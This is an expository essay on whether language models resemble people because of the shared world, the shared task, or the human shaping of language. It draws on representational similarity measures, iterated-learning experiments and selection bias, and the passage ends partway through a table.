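# How human-shaped language biases what neural networks learn, and how far it explains their likeness to human minds

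## The resemblance between language models and people, and three ways to explain it

Language models are neural networks trained to predict missing or following pieces of text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When researchers test them in psychology experiments, their results often resemble those of people. They group concepts in similar ways and follow many of the same rules of word order and grammar. Their internal activity also partly predicts brain recordings of people reading the same sentences. Researchers disagree about why language models resemble people in these ways.

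Western listeners tend to hear two notes an octave apart, one vibrating twice as fast as the other, as unusually alike. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave several GPT models pairs of tones as written frequencies rather than sounds, and prompted them to rate how similar each pair was. They compared the answers with newly collected human ratings, which could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. (Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.95.) Rated similarity fell as the tones moved apart, then jumped at twelve semitones, which is one octave. When the researchers turned GPT-3's ratings into a map with similar tones close together, the tones lay along a spiral with one octave to each turn, the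 same spiral psychologists had long drawn for human listeners.

So a network that cannot hear reproduced a fact about human hearing. Perhaps any capable learner would arrange tones this way. Or perhaps the network picked up the pattern from its training text, because the people who wrote it hear octaves and wrote accordingly. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Marjieh and colleagues wanted to find out how much about perception can be extracted from language. They compare the task to landing on a planet whose inhabitants have left only an archive of text, and trying to work out from it how those inhabitants perceived the world.

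Papers in this area often say that human-like structure "emerges". Du (2024) uses the word in the title *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that such concepts "can emerge purely from language prediction". The word is a fair description of the procedure, since nobody programmed the concepts in, but it leaves open whether the training text already contained them.

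### Networks, training and inductive bias

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes on the result. A new network has random weights, so its output is useless until training adjusts them. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next example.

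A language model's examples come from text. In next-word prediction, the network is given a phrase such as "the moon goes around the" and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The word that the writer actually used serves as the right answer. Some models instead fill in gaps in the middle of a passage, on the same principle, and neither method requires anyone to label the data by hand. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) uses the example of GPT-2, an early model that had over 1.5 billion adjustable weights and learned from more than 8 million documents. Hasson and colleagues point out that people produced the text, so human behaviour still shapes what counts as a right answer.

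While a network processes an input, each of its units has some level of activity, and the whole pattern of activity is the network's representation of that input. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains the usual way of picturing such patterns in brains. Each neuron has its own axis, so a pattern of activity is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. The same picture works for networks, with units in place of neurons. A trained network's learned solution consists of its representations and the steps by which it does its task.

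Examples alone never determine which solution a learner will reach. Most people who see 2, 4, 8 will continue with 16, but 14 also fits, by the rule n² − n + 2. The data allow both, so the preference for doubling comes from the person. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. Networks have such biases too, and *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a tendency to learn simple features of the input before complicated ones. If networks and people share enough biases, they could end up alike even on data that humans had not shaped. But a network with rather different biases could also look human if its training data already carried human preferences.

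### Eddington's net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, Eddington (1939) imagines an ichthyologist who studies the sea by casting a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones, which the net cannot catch. The conclusion will hold for every catch the man makes, but it is really a fact about his mesh. Broad, in his review of the book, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, adds that the man could have deduced the law by examining his net, without measuring a fish, and would then have worded it as a law about the fish he can catch.

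The ichthyologist's mistake is now called selection bias, an error of inference that arises when something related to the question has filtered the cases observed. Eddington was thinking of physics, and his net stood for the human senses and intellect. For language models, the catch is the set of languages available for training, all of which people managed to learn and kept using. A likeness between people and a network trained on these languages may therefore result from how the languages were filtered.

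The resemblance may also have causes other than the human shape of language. Eddington's ichthyologist, who fished with a two-inch mesh, also concluded from his catch that all sea creatures have gills, and nothing about that mesh favours creatures with gills. Similarly, showing that human-shaped language biases what models learn is not enough to dismiss every likeness between models and people. One has to ask of each likeness whether that bias could have produced it.

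### Behaviour, representation, algorithm

Language models can resemble people in behaviour, by giving the same answers, as with the octaves; in representation, by arranging inputs in the same way in their internal activity; or in algorithm, by going through the same steps. Evidence for one kind of resemblance is not automatically evidence for another.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that networks can behave identically while representing their inputs differently. They study a network simple enough to analyse completely. One table of weights, W₁, turns the input x into hidden activity W₁x, and a second, W₂, turns the hidden activity into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible transformation Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. This allows very different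 hidden representations. On a task that sorts items into a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights for which the items' representations trace the outline of an elephant, with no change in the outputs.

Braun and colleagues also show that the freedom to arrange representations differently while giving the same answers mostly disappears for networks that do the task with the smallest possible weights, or that must keep working when random noise disturbs the weights. In such networks, the task determines which items are represented near each other. Accuracy on new inputs or robustness to noise in the inputs is not enough to have this effect. Matching representations are therefore evidence that two systems share more than their answers, possibly a pressure toward economy or robustness.

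Similar representations don't establish a shared algorithm either. Two calculators may both store 12 and 13 in binary and multiply them to get 156, while one adds up thirteen 12s and the other uses a shortcut. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) make the same point about neural networks and brains. Networks with different designs, some reading a sentence strictly in order and some using the words on both sides of a gap at once, all develop representations that correlate with brain activity, and no design clearly correlates best. It is unlikely that they all use the brain's algorithm. To show a shared algorithm, Tosato and colleagues propose disabling or stimulating parts of each system and checking whether comparable disturbances have comparable effects.

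The same objection has come up in linguistics. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer commentators who argue that we can't conclude anything about how people process sentences from a model's human-like behaviour. They reply that when different architectures converge on similar representations, those representations make good hypotheses about the brain. That seems right, and it is more modest than claiming that the model works like a person.

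### How to compare two sets of representations

The activity of two systems is hard to compare directly, because a unit in one network has no particular counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances. Researchers record each system's activity for the same set of items, measure how far apart every pair of items lies within each system, and then correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation measures how closely the two systems agree on which items are near each other and which are far apart.

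Human judgements can supply such distances too. Psychologists often show people three objects and ask for the odd one out. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing such choices, uses a suit, a flamingo and a car as its example. Here are invented activities for these objects in three networks of two units each, with the resulting distances.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
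| Suit | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Car | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| Flamingo | (−2, 0) | (0, −4) | (1, −1) |
| Distance suit–car | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Distance suit–flamingo | 3.16 | 6.32 | 2.00 |
| Distance car–flamingo | 3.16 | 6.32 | 3.16 |

B is A rotated a quarter turn and doubled in size, so all its distances are twice as large and the RSA correlation between the two is exactly 1, even though their activities look unrelated. In both, the flamingo is the odd one out. In C, the suit is next to the flamingo and the car is the odd one out, and the correlation with A is −0.5.

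Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the study of neural networks, follows the same idea with a different similarity. First subtract each unit's average over the items (in the table the averages are already zero). Then, for every pair of items, multiply their activities unit by unit and add up. For suit and flamingo in network A this gives 1 × (−2) + 1 × 0 = −2. Doing this for all pairs, including each item with itself, yields a table of similarities for each network, K for one and L for the other, and

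CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by the same factor does not change the result, so A and B again score 1. A and C score 28/40, or 0.70.

Networks A and C disagree about the odd one out, yet CKA gives them a similarity of 0.70, while RSA gives −0.5. Part of the problem is the tiny sample. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual way of computing CKA can inflate scores when there are few items. The measures are also sensitive to different things, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that the choice between them can change which systems are judged to be alike.

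A similarity score also needs a baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights resembled one another more (CKA 0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Much of the similarity came from their shared architecture. Studies therefore need a control network, which is like the network under study but untrained or trained on other data. Xu and colleagues make a comparable check when they use a language model's representations to pick the odd one out of three objects. LLaMA3-70B agreed with people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. FastText thus achieved about half of LLaMA3-70B's gain over guessing.

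Even a high score against a good baseline can miss much of what a network does. Lampinen and colleagues studied networks that had learned to compute both an easy and a hard feature of their input perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, these networks looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. If brains and language models have the same imbalance, a strong match between them might reflect only the easy features.

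### Three explanations

The shared-world explanation is that networks resemble people because both model the same reality. For example, a string that sounds one note also vibrates at twice that note's frequency, so the octave exists in the physics regardless of whether anyone is listening. Hasson and colleagues argue similarly that, with enough examples, a face-recognition network's internal arrangement of faces generally reflects how faces vary in the world, and that one should be careful about crediting this arrangement to the network. The best-known statement of the idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that different networks converge on a common model of reality.

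According to the shared-task explanation, networks resemble people because the task has few good solutions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a strong version of this for pairs of networks that solve a hard enough task using no more units than necessary. If a linear transformation maps the final layer of one such network onto the final layer of the other, their earlier layers also match, and their individual units correspond one to one. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable". On this view, any economical system for handling tones would arrive at the pitch spiral.

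The human-data explanation is that networks resemble people because their training data already reflect the structure of human minds. For example, musicians give notes an octave apart the same letter name, and centuries of writing about music do the same. When Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its ratings, the explanations correctly mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says more generally that languages record the small but important part of people's world models that is worth sharing. A network trained on language therefore learns from information that people have already selected.

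These explanations can all be partly true at once. The physics of strings may have shaped human hearing, hearing may have shaped what people wrote, and a network short of capacity may have settled on the spiral as the most compact way to store it all. How much each explanation accounts for may also vary by subject. In the experiments of Marjieh and colleagues, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for pitch but only 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute on the same note. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models came closer to patterns of human brain activity for most dimensions of word meaning, but not for emotion or causality.

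## How languages come to fit the people who learn them

The human-data explanation assumes that languages carry traces of their speakers' minds. Children master a first language within a few years, from a small sample of its possible sentences, which would be surprising unless languages and brains fitted each other. Researchers disagree about whether brains evolved to suit language or languages changed to suit brains.

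Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, argue that languages fit their learners almost entirely because the languages changed. Researchers make the same point in the University of Edinburgh's *The “alien language” experiment*, saying that language "has adapted to be good at being learned by us". Languages adapt through ordinary use. People repeat the words and constructions they learned easily, and the next generation hears those. People forget or garble the difficult ones, which then drop out.

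Christiansen and Chater argue mainly that languages change too quickly for genes to adapt to them. Those who believe in an inborn language faculty often compare language with vision, for which the brain has specialised inborn wiring. But the visual world stayed much the same during the tens of millions of years in which primate vision evolved, whereas language is probably only 100,000 to 200,000 years old and changes quickly. The whole Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi, may descend from a single language spoken about 10,000 years ago. By the time genes had adapted to one grammar, another would have replaced it. In the computer simulations that Christiansen and Chater cite, genes changed too slowly to keep up with fast-changing languages, and the languages adapted to the genes instead.

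Christiansen and Chater reject the argument that genes could adapt to features shared by all languages because such features would stay constant. They call it circular, since the inborn language faculty was supposed to explain why all languages have these features, so the features can't have existed before the faculty adapted to them. They conclude that the brain has no inborn machinery reserved for language, apart perhaps from some adaptations for speech. On their account, people learn languages with general abilities, above all the ability to learn sequences, and the limits of those abilities have shaped the languages.

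### Learning from other learners

Iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner, could shape languages in this way. Smith (2025) points out in *Iterated Learning* that music and social stereotypes also spread like this. The experimental method goes back at least to 1932, when the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce a story or picture from memory and passed each reproduction on to the next person.

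Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains why such a chain would favour rules. Nobody hears every sentence of a language, so each generation has to rebuild it from a sample, a constraint researchers call the bottleneck. A rule survives if the next learner hears a few examples of it, whereas an arbitrary name for a thing survives only if the learner hears that name. Most readers can understand the phrase "cyan pentagon" without having met it before, because English is compositional: the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine.

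In the late 1990s several researchers simulated such chains on computers. The learners began with random pairings of signals and meanings, and compositional languages emerged after many generations, even though the learning programs differed widely. Up to a point, the fewer examples each learner received, the faster this happened. But as Kirby concedes, a sceptic could object that the programmers had unknowingly built a preference for compositional languages into the learners. Answering this objection requires a model in which the learner's bias is an explicit number.

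### A chain of learners with a known bias

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, supplied such a model. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability P(h) for every possible language h. The learner then hears some utterances d from a member of the previous generation and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d).

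Here P(d|h) is the chance that a speaker of h would produce the utterances d, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner uses the posterior, P(h|d), to choose a language and then speaks it, producing the utterances from which the next learner learns.

The prior expresses the learner's inductive bias in numbers and determines how much evidence the learner needs before adopting a given language. Griffiths and Kalish stress that the prior need not be inborn or specific to language. Limited memory, experience in other areas and general habits of learning all contribute to it.

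Suppose there are only two languages, a regular one with a prior of 0.6 and an irregular one with 0.4. Each learner hears a single utterance, which points to the wrong language with probability 0.1. After a regular-sounding utterance, the posterior for the regular language is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

After an irregular-sounding one, it is

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.14.

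Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample, choosing each language with a probability equal to its posterior. People match their choices to probabilities this way in many experiments. Someone who learns from a regular speaker then becomes a regular speaker with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. For someone who learns from an irregular speaker, the probability is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.22.

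If everyone starts out speaking the irregular language, 22% of the next generation will speak the regular one, then 36%, then 45%. The figure reaches 59% after ten generations and levels off at 60%, which is the prior probability learners give to the regular language. At that point, about 9% of the population switches in each direction every generation.

This follows from Bayes' rule, whatever the numbers. If the share of people speaking each language already equals its prior, the chance of hearing utterances d is exactly the P(d) in Bayes' rule. The chance that a learner hears d and then chooses language h is therefore P(h|d) × P(d), which equals P(d|h) × P(h). Summed over everything the learner might have heard, this comes to P(h), because a speaker of h must say something and so the values of P(d|h) sum to 1. The next generation therefore has the same shares as the last.

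Griffiths and Kalish also show that the chain approaches these shares from any starting point, as long as it can move from any language to any other. That condition fails if the two languages have nothing in common and no utterance is ever misleading, because every learner then copies the previous one. The original language's influence fades because it is only one piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner. Giving each learner more utterances slows the approach but doesn't change the end point.

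Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested the prediction on people. Each participant learned how one quantity depends on another, using the previous participant's answers as examples. As this was repeated from one participant to the next, the answers converged on relations that matched the participants' biases.

### Why a universal pattern does not reveal a strong bias

The outcome changes if learners always pick the likeliest language instead of sampling. When utterances mislead one time in ten, the regular language has a probability of 0.93 after a regular-sounding utterance and 0.14 after an irregular-sounding one. These learners therefore choose the regular language in the first case and the irregular language in the second. Each language then loses 10% of its speakers to the other in every generation, and the population ends up evenly split. Any prior for the regular language between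 0.5 and 0.9 leads to the same split, so the learners' preference for regularity does not show in the result.

If utterances mislead with probability 0.45, an irregular-sounding utterance is such weak evidence that the posterior probability of the regular language is still 0.55. Learners who always pick the most probable language therefore choose the regular one whatever they hear, and after one generation everyone speaks it.

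| Final share of regular speakers (prior 0.6) | Utterances mislead 10% of the time | Utterances mislead 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learners who sample | 60% | 60% |
| Learners who pick the likeliest language | 50% | 100% |

These learners favour regularity by only 60 to 40, and 56 to 44 would have had the same effect, but a linguist who found only regular languages might conclude that people cannot learn irregular ones. Overlap between the languages can also amplify a bias. Suppose half of all utterances are the same in both languages, and 5% of the rest point to the wrong language. A maximiser that hears an utterance common to both chooses the language it preferred at the start, so the regular language ends up with about 95% of the speakers, even if its prior probability is barely above one half.

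Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, show how far this can go with a larger set of languages. Each language expresses four meanings, and each meaning belongs to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to conjugations. Of the 256 possible languages, four are completely regular because they put every meaning in the same class. The learners' prior gives those four a combined probability of 2.3%. Their share rises to 58% when maximisers learn from ten examples each, with 5% errors, and to 84% when they learn from three. Languages that put every meaning in a different class fall from 8% of the prior to nothing.

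In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths conclude that weak learning biases can produce strong linguistic universals. The strength of the bias often makes no difference, as long as it favours the same languages. But some bias has to exist. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior probability, no kind of language came to dominate. They infer from the regularity of real languages that human learners are not blank slates.

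The same model may explain why the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more frequent than others, the frequent ones more often had irregular forms. Learners hear the past tense of a common verb often enough to memorise it, but they have to use a rule to guess the past tense of a rare one.

People are unlikely to be pure samplers or pure maximisers, so nobody can work backwards from the world's languages to exact human priors. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) combined a model with experiments on adults in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, and also found no simple relation between learners' biases and the structure of their languages. A language model trained on a strongly regular language gets strong evidence for regularity, even if the people who made the language had only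 a slight preference for it. The language model could then behave more regularly than those people would have without that language to learn from.

### Chains of people in the laboratory

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested whether structure builds up when the learners are real people. They told university students that they would learn an alien language, made up of names for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, with an arrow indicating horizontal, bouncing or spiralling motion. Each picture's original name was a different random string of two to four syllables.

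Each student studied the names of 14 pictures and then had to name all 27 pictures in the set. The researchers took these answers as the new language, split it at random into 14 pairs to show and 13 to hold back, and taught the 14 to the next student. They ran four chains of ten students. No student knew that the names came from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had not studied. The students were trying to reproduce the language and did not intend to improve it.

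The languages nevertheless became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured error as the average difference between each student's names and the previous student's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). The error fell by an average of 0.75 between the start and the end of a chain. Late in some chains, students reproduced the language perfectly, including the names they had never seen.

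They could do so because the languages had lost most of their words. The four chains each started with 27 names and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4. The surviving words covered sensible groups of pictures. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was *tuge* and everything that spiralled was *poi*, while bouncing objects had three names according to their shape. A student who had seen half of the pictures could work out the names of the rest. All four chains stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant remarked that colour was not important to these aliens. Kirby and colleagues connect this with a known human tendency to expect words to refer to shapes, which would mean that a habit of the learners had become a feature of the language.

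Such a language is easy to learn but of little use for telling things apart. So Kirby and colleagues ran four more chains with a filter. Whenever a student had given several pictures the same name, the next student saw that name with only one of them, chosen at random. The students did not know about the filter, which stood in for the need to be understood.

This time the chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 words, and the error still fell by 0.43. The names had developed parts with their own meanings. In one language, the beginning of a name gave the colour, the middle the shape and the end the motion, so *nehoplo*, *lahoplo* and *rehoplo* meant the same moving shape in different colours. The language had become compositional, with a few irregularities, although no student had intended this.

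Four chains per condition is a small sample, but Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reports that Beckner and colleagues confirmed the result in a larger replication. Kirby describes later experiments that replaced the artificial filter with real communication. Two people learned a language, used it to pick out pictures for each other, and passed it on to the next pair. Compositional languages emerged again. When the same pair kept playing with no new learners, the names stayed arbitrary, because two people who already know a list of names don't need rules. Compositional structure thus seems to arise when a language must be both learned by new people and understood in use.

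A more serious worry is that all the students already spoke a compositional language. Kirby and colleagues reply that if the students had simply imposed their own grammar, the chains without a filter would have become compositional too. This is a good argument that native language isn't the whole explanation, but English may still have made the compositional solution easier to find.

Evidence from recently formed sign languages avoids this problem. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had grown up with only improvised gestures came together in a school and developed shared signs, which later groups of children learned and changed. Earlier signers had shown the manner and path of a movement in one gesture, as people usually do when they improvise, but later groups tended to sign them one after the other. Kirby describes an experiment in which hearing adults passed improvised gestures down chains,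 and in some chains the gestures split in the same way. The children already had modern human brains, so the Nicaraguan case shows how learning and use can shape a language, but not how those brains evolved.

Similar changes occur outside language. Kirby reports that when each person in a chain copied the previous person's drawing from memory, the drawings grew simpler, but not when people could see the drawing they were copying. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (Cornish, Dale and colleagues, 2017) reports that sequences developed statistics like those of language when people were only recalling strings.

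### Chains of neural networks

The mathematics of iterated learning also applies to learners that aren't human. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026), Jarvis, Klein and Rosman analysed chains of neural networks in which each network learns to label inputs, and its outputs become the labels that the next network learns from. Deep linear networks, the simple kind that Braun, Grant and Saxe studied, tend to learn patterns that many items share before they learn details specific to single items. If a network passes on its labels before it has learned everything, it passes on mostly the shared patterns.

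Jarvis and colleagues found that the chains uncovered compositional structure in the labels after several generations. The resulting networks could do better on new combinations than a single network whose training was stopped at the ideal moment. An earlier workshop paper, *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), had shown that iterated learning works only in networks with more than one layer of weights. The networks in the chains learned to ignore misleading features of the input only when the training set was extremely large, which Jarvis and colleagues call "weak systematic generalization".

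Compositional languages are also easier for networks to learn. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) tested a large language model and several recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, on artificial languages with more or less compositional structure. More structure led to better generalisation, closer agreement between separate networks and answers more like those of human learners. The recurrent networks are the better evidence because they had not already learned from human text, which may be the source of the large language model's preference.

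These results weaken one version of the human-data explanation. If networks are already biased towards compositional languages, a network that handles compositional phrases as people do may not have acquired that bias from its training text. In learning and passing on language, people may have selected some properties that are easy for many kinds of learner to learn. Human data alone can explain a resemblance only if it involves a property that people are biased towards and untrained networks are not.

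### Did the brain adapt to language too?

Pinker and Bloom hold that natural selection gave humans a language faculty because it made them better communicators, which challenges the view that learning and use created most of the structure of language. Kirby sets out the case for Pinker and Bloom's position before criticising it. Compositionality lets people express an endless range of new ideas, every human language has it, and other species have little or nothing like it. It looks designed for communication, and biologists normally explain apparent design by natural selection.

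Noam Chomsky also attributes the structure of language to human biology, but with less emphasis on communication. He originally proposed a detailed universal grammar, an inborn plan for all human languages in which the child only has to choose certain settings. His later theory assumes much less inborn structure. Pleyer and Hartmann (2019) explain in *Constructing a Consensus on Language Evolution?* that its core is a single operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can itself be joined to others. Repeating Merge puts phrases inside phrases, which is called recursion.

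A modest mutation might have produced such a simple operation, without genes having to adapt to a changing language. Christiansen and Chater admit that their argument about time does not necessarily rule this out, so they argue against it with evidence about how people handle nested sentences. Hardly anyone can follow "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", and speakers in several languages almost never produce such sentences. Chomsky usually answers that people's grammar allows unlimited nesting but their memory does not. Christiansen and Chater object that the difficulty of the same construction varies between languages and with education, which a fixed memory limit would not explain. Their evidence suggests that people acquire much of their skill with nesting through practice, though that practice may build on an inborn ability to combine phrases.

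Smith takes the middle position that culture and genes shaped each other. Only humans have language, which suggests that it has some basis in human biology. People must be able to learn signals from others, recognise that a signal expresses an intention, and connect parts of signals with parts of meanings. Smith notes that other animals have versions of these abilities. Dogs, for instance, can learn to distinguish an instruction to take a bone to a ball from one to take the ball to the bone. Evolution may have strengthened these abilities in humans once culture made them useful.

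Kirby describes a simulation of this coevolution by Thompson, Kirby and Smith. Learners inherited genes that set their prior preference between two types of language, and those whose language best matched that of the rest of their generation had more offspring. Whether the population began with no bias or with an absolute constraint, nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type of language, with only a very weak inborn preference for it. Cultural transmission amplified the weak preference so much that a stronger one brought no advantage, so mutations gradually weakened the strong ones. In simulations without cultural transmission, strong constraints did evolve.

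Coevolution therefore gives some support to Christiansen and Chater, since it predicts that inborn biases specific to language will be weak. However, this argument holds only if learners amplify their biases. In a chain of samplers, languages mirror the prior, so a stronger bias would have visible effects and natural selection could act on it. Pleyer and Hartmann find that the two camps have moved closer together. Many of Chomsky's followers now assume a much smaller inborn faculty, while some of their opponents allow for genetic adaptations to language, or at least to communication.

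Evans and Levinson question how much uniformity among languages there is to explain. In their survey of the differences among the world's 6,000 to 8,000 languages, cited by Christiansen and Chater, they conclude that even recursion is not found in every language. This variety is a problem for a detailed universal grammar but a smaller one for iterated learning, which can produce variety as well as uniformity. Among the samplers with a prior of 0.6, for example, two people in five go on speaking the irregular language indefinitely. The variety also means that a feature of English may reflect the history of English more than anything common to human minds. A network that acquired such a feature from English could resemble English speakers without resembling people in general.

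## How a human filter on language biases what we can infer about networks

People have shaped languages to suit their own abilities, so a network that learns a language may pick up human traits that nobody set out to teach it. A causal diagram helps us trace how this happens. It shows everything involved, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Medical researchers use such diagrams to work out why two things occur together.

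For a language model trained only on text, the diagram has four arrows. One runs from the world to minds, because evolution and experience fit people to their surroundings. Another runs from the world to language, because people talk about what is around them. A third runs from minds to language, and the fourth runs from language to the network. No other arrow reaches the network, because its training data included no pictures of flamingos or recordings of octaves.

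A match between minds and the network can therefore come entirely through language. Suppose most people thought of whales as fish and wrote about them that way. A network trained on their texts would put whales near fish too, even if it had no tendency of its own to do so. The writers affect the network only through their texts. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives the general rule that holding an intermediate step fixed blocks the flow of information from a cause to its outcome. To find out how much of a resemblance comes through language, researchers have to change the language and check whether the resemblance changes too.

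The shared-world explanation uses the same diagram but starts from a common cause. Smoking both yellows people's fingers and causes cancer, so, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out, scrubbing smokers' hands would not prevent cancer. In the same way, the physics of vibrating strings may have shaped both human hearing and what musicians wrote. Even then, the physics reaches the network only through the writing.

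The shared-task explanation adds the demands of the task to the diagram, with one arrow to minds and one to the network. If there are only a few good ways to handle language, evolution and training could each have found the same one, without the network copying anything from minds. But a language model's task is to predict human text, so the diagram also needs an arrow from language to the demands of the task. Different solutions might work well for other languages.

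### Is "selection bias" the right name?

Epidemiologists use the term "selection bias" in two ways. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, it traditionally refers to errors in choosing a representative sample. In research on causes, it means more narrowly that the supposed cause and the outcome both affect who ends up in the study. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) contrasts this with confounding, where the two have a common cause. The classic example of the narrower kind is a study of hospital patients. Two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively related among patients, because a patient who lacks one probably had another reason to be in hospital.

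Human languages are an unrepresentative sample of the languages that could exist, which is selection bias in the traditional sense. It is not selection bias in the narrower sense, in which the filter itself creates a false link between human and network abilities, because languages survived based on whether people could learn and use them, and no neural networks existed to influence which ones did. But the filter does remove the languages that researchers would need to measure how closely those abilities are linked.

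The filtering also doesn't explain why a particular network resembles people. That resemblance comes either from minds shaping the language the network learns from, or from a common cause that shapes both minds and the network. The term "selection bias" fits the mistake of concluding that networks share human preferences because they do well on human languages, but not the process that made the networks human-like.

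### What drops out along the way

Languages disappear when people fail to learn them or stop using them, as iterated learning would predict. They also die through conquest and migration, so a language's survival is only a rough guide to how learnable people find it.

Most of what people say never becomes training text because nobody writes it down, and writers leave out what their readers already know. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, note that language models do best in English and other languages with huge amounts of text online, and that most tests of their grammar have used English. The amount of English online has a lot to do with history and money, and very little to do with how the human mind works.

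Researchers also choose which network designs to keep. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which information at one position in a text can direct attention to any other position. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains that transformers are better than the older recurrent networks at learning links between distant words, which are important in language. Engineers adopted the design partly because it worked well on human text. So even a transformer that has never processed a human sentence may have a design that was chosen partly because it suits human language.

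The essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues instead that the most capable AI systems share almost the same architecture because few kinds of mind work well, which is a version of the shared-task explanation. But engineers also copy whatever worked for their competitors, and that alone would produce a lot of uniformity.

Researchers also choose how to measure resemblance. Yamins and Nayebi explain that if two networks have the same units, except that one network has fifty copies of one unit, a linear fit from one network to the other can discount the copies, whereas representational similarity analysis may give a very low similarity score. They cite a comparison of three common measures across many models in which the correlations between the measures' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A researcher who can pick among measures, layers and sets of sentences has many chances to find a match. If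 two unrelated systems have a 5% chance of passing each test of resemblance, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one of twenty independent tests.

The narrower meaning of selection bias does apply here. Whether a network attracts attention may depend on how capable it is and how human it looks. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that this kind of selection can distort the relation between two things, though researchers often assume that it distorts only averages. Capability and human-likeness could be related quite differently among well-known networks than among all networks.

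These choices don't always exaggerate the resemblance. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often measure networks against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, they point out that the Go program AlphaGo trained on over 100 million games, while the champion it beat, Lee Sedol, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning involves far more examples than people usually assume. His cases come from vision and games, but he says the same biases affect judgements about language.

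### A hundred invented codes

Looking only at languages that have survived can hide much of what neural networks can learn. Suppose people can learn 20 of 100 conceivable communication codes, and networks easily learn 15 of those 20 but also 40 of the 80 that people cannot learn.

| | Networks learn easily | Networks do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can learn | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| People cannot learn | 40 | 40 | 80 |
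| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

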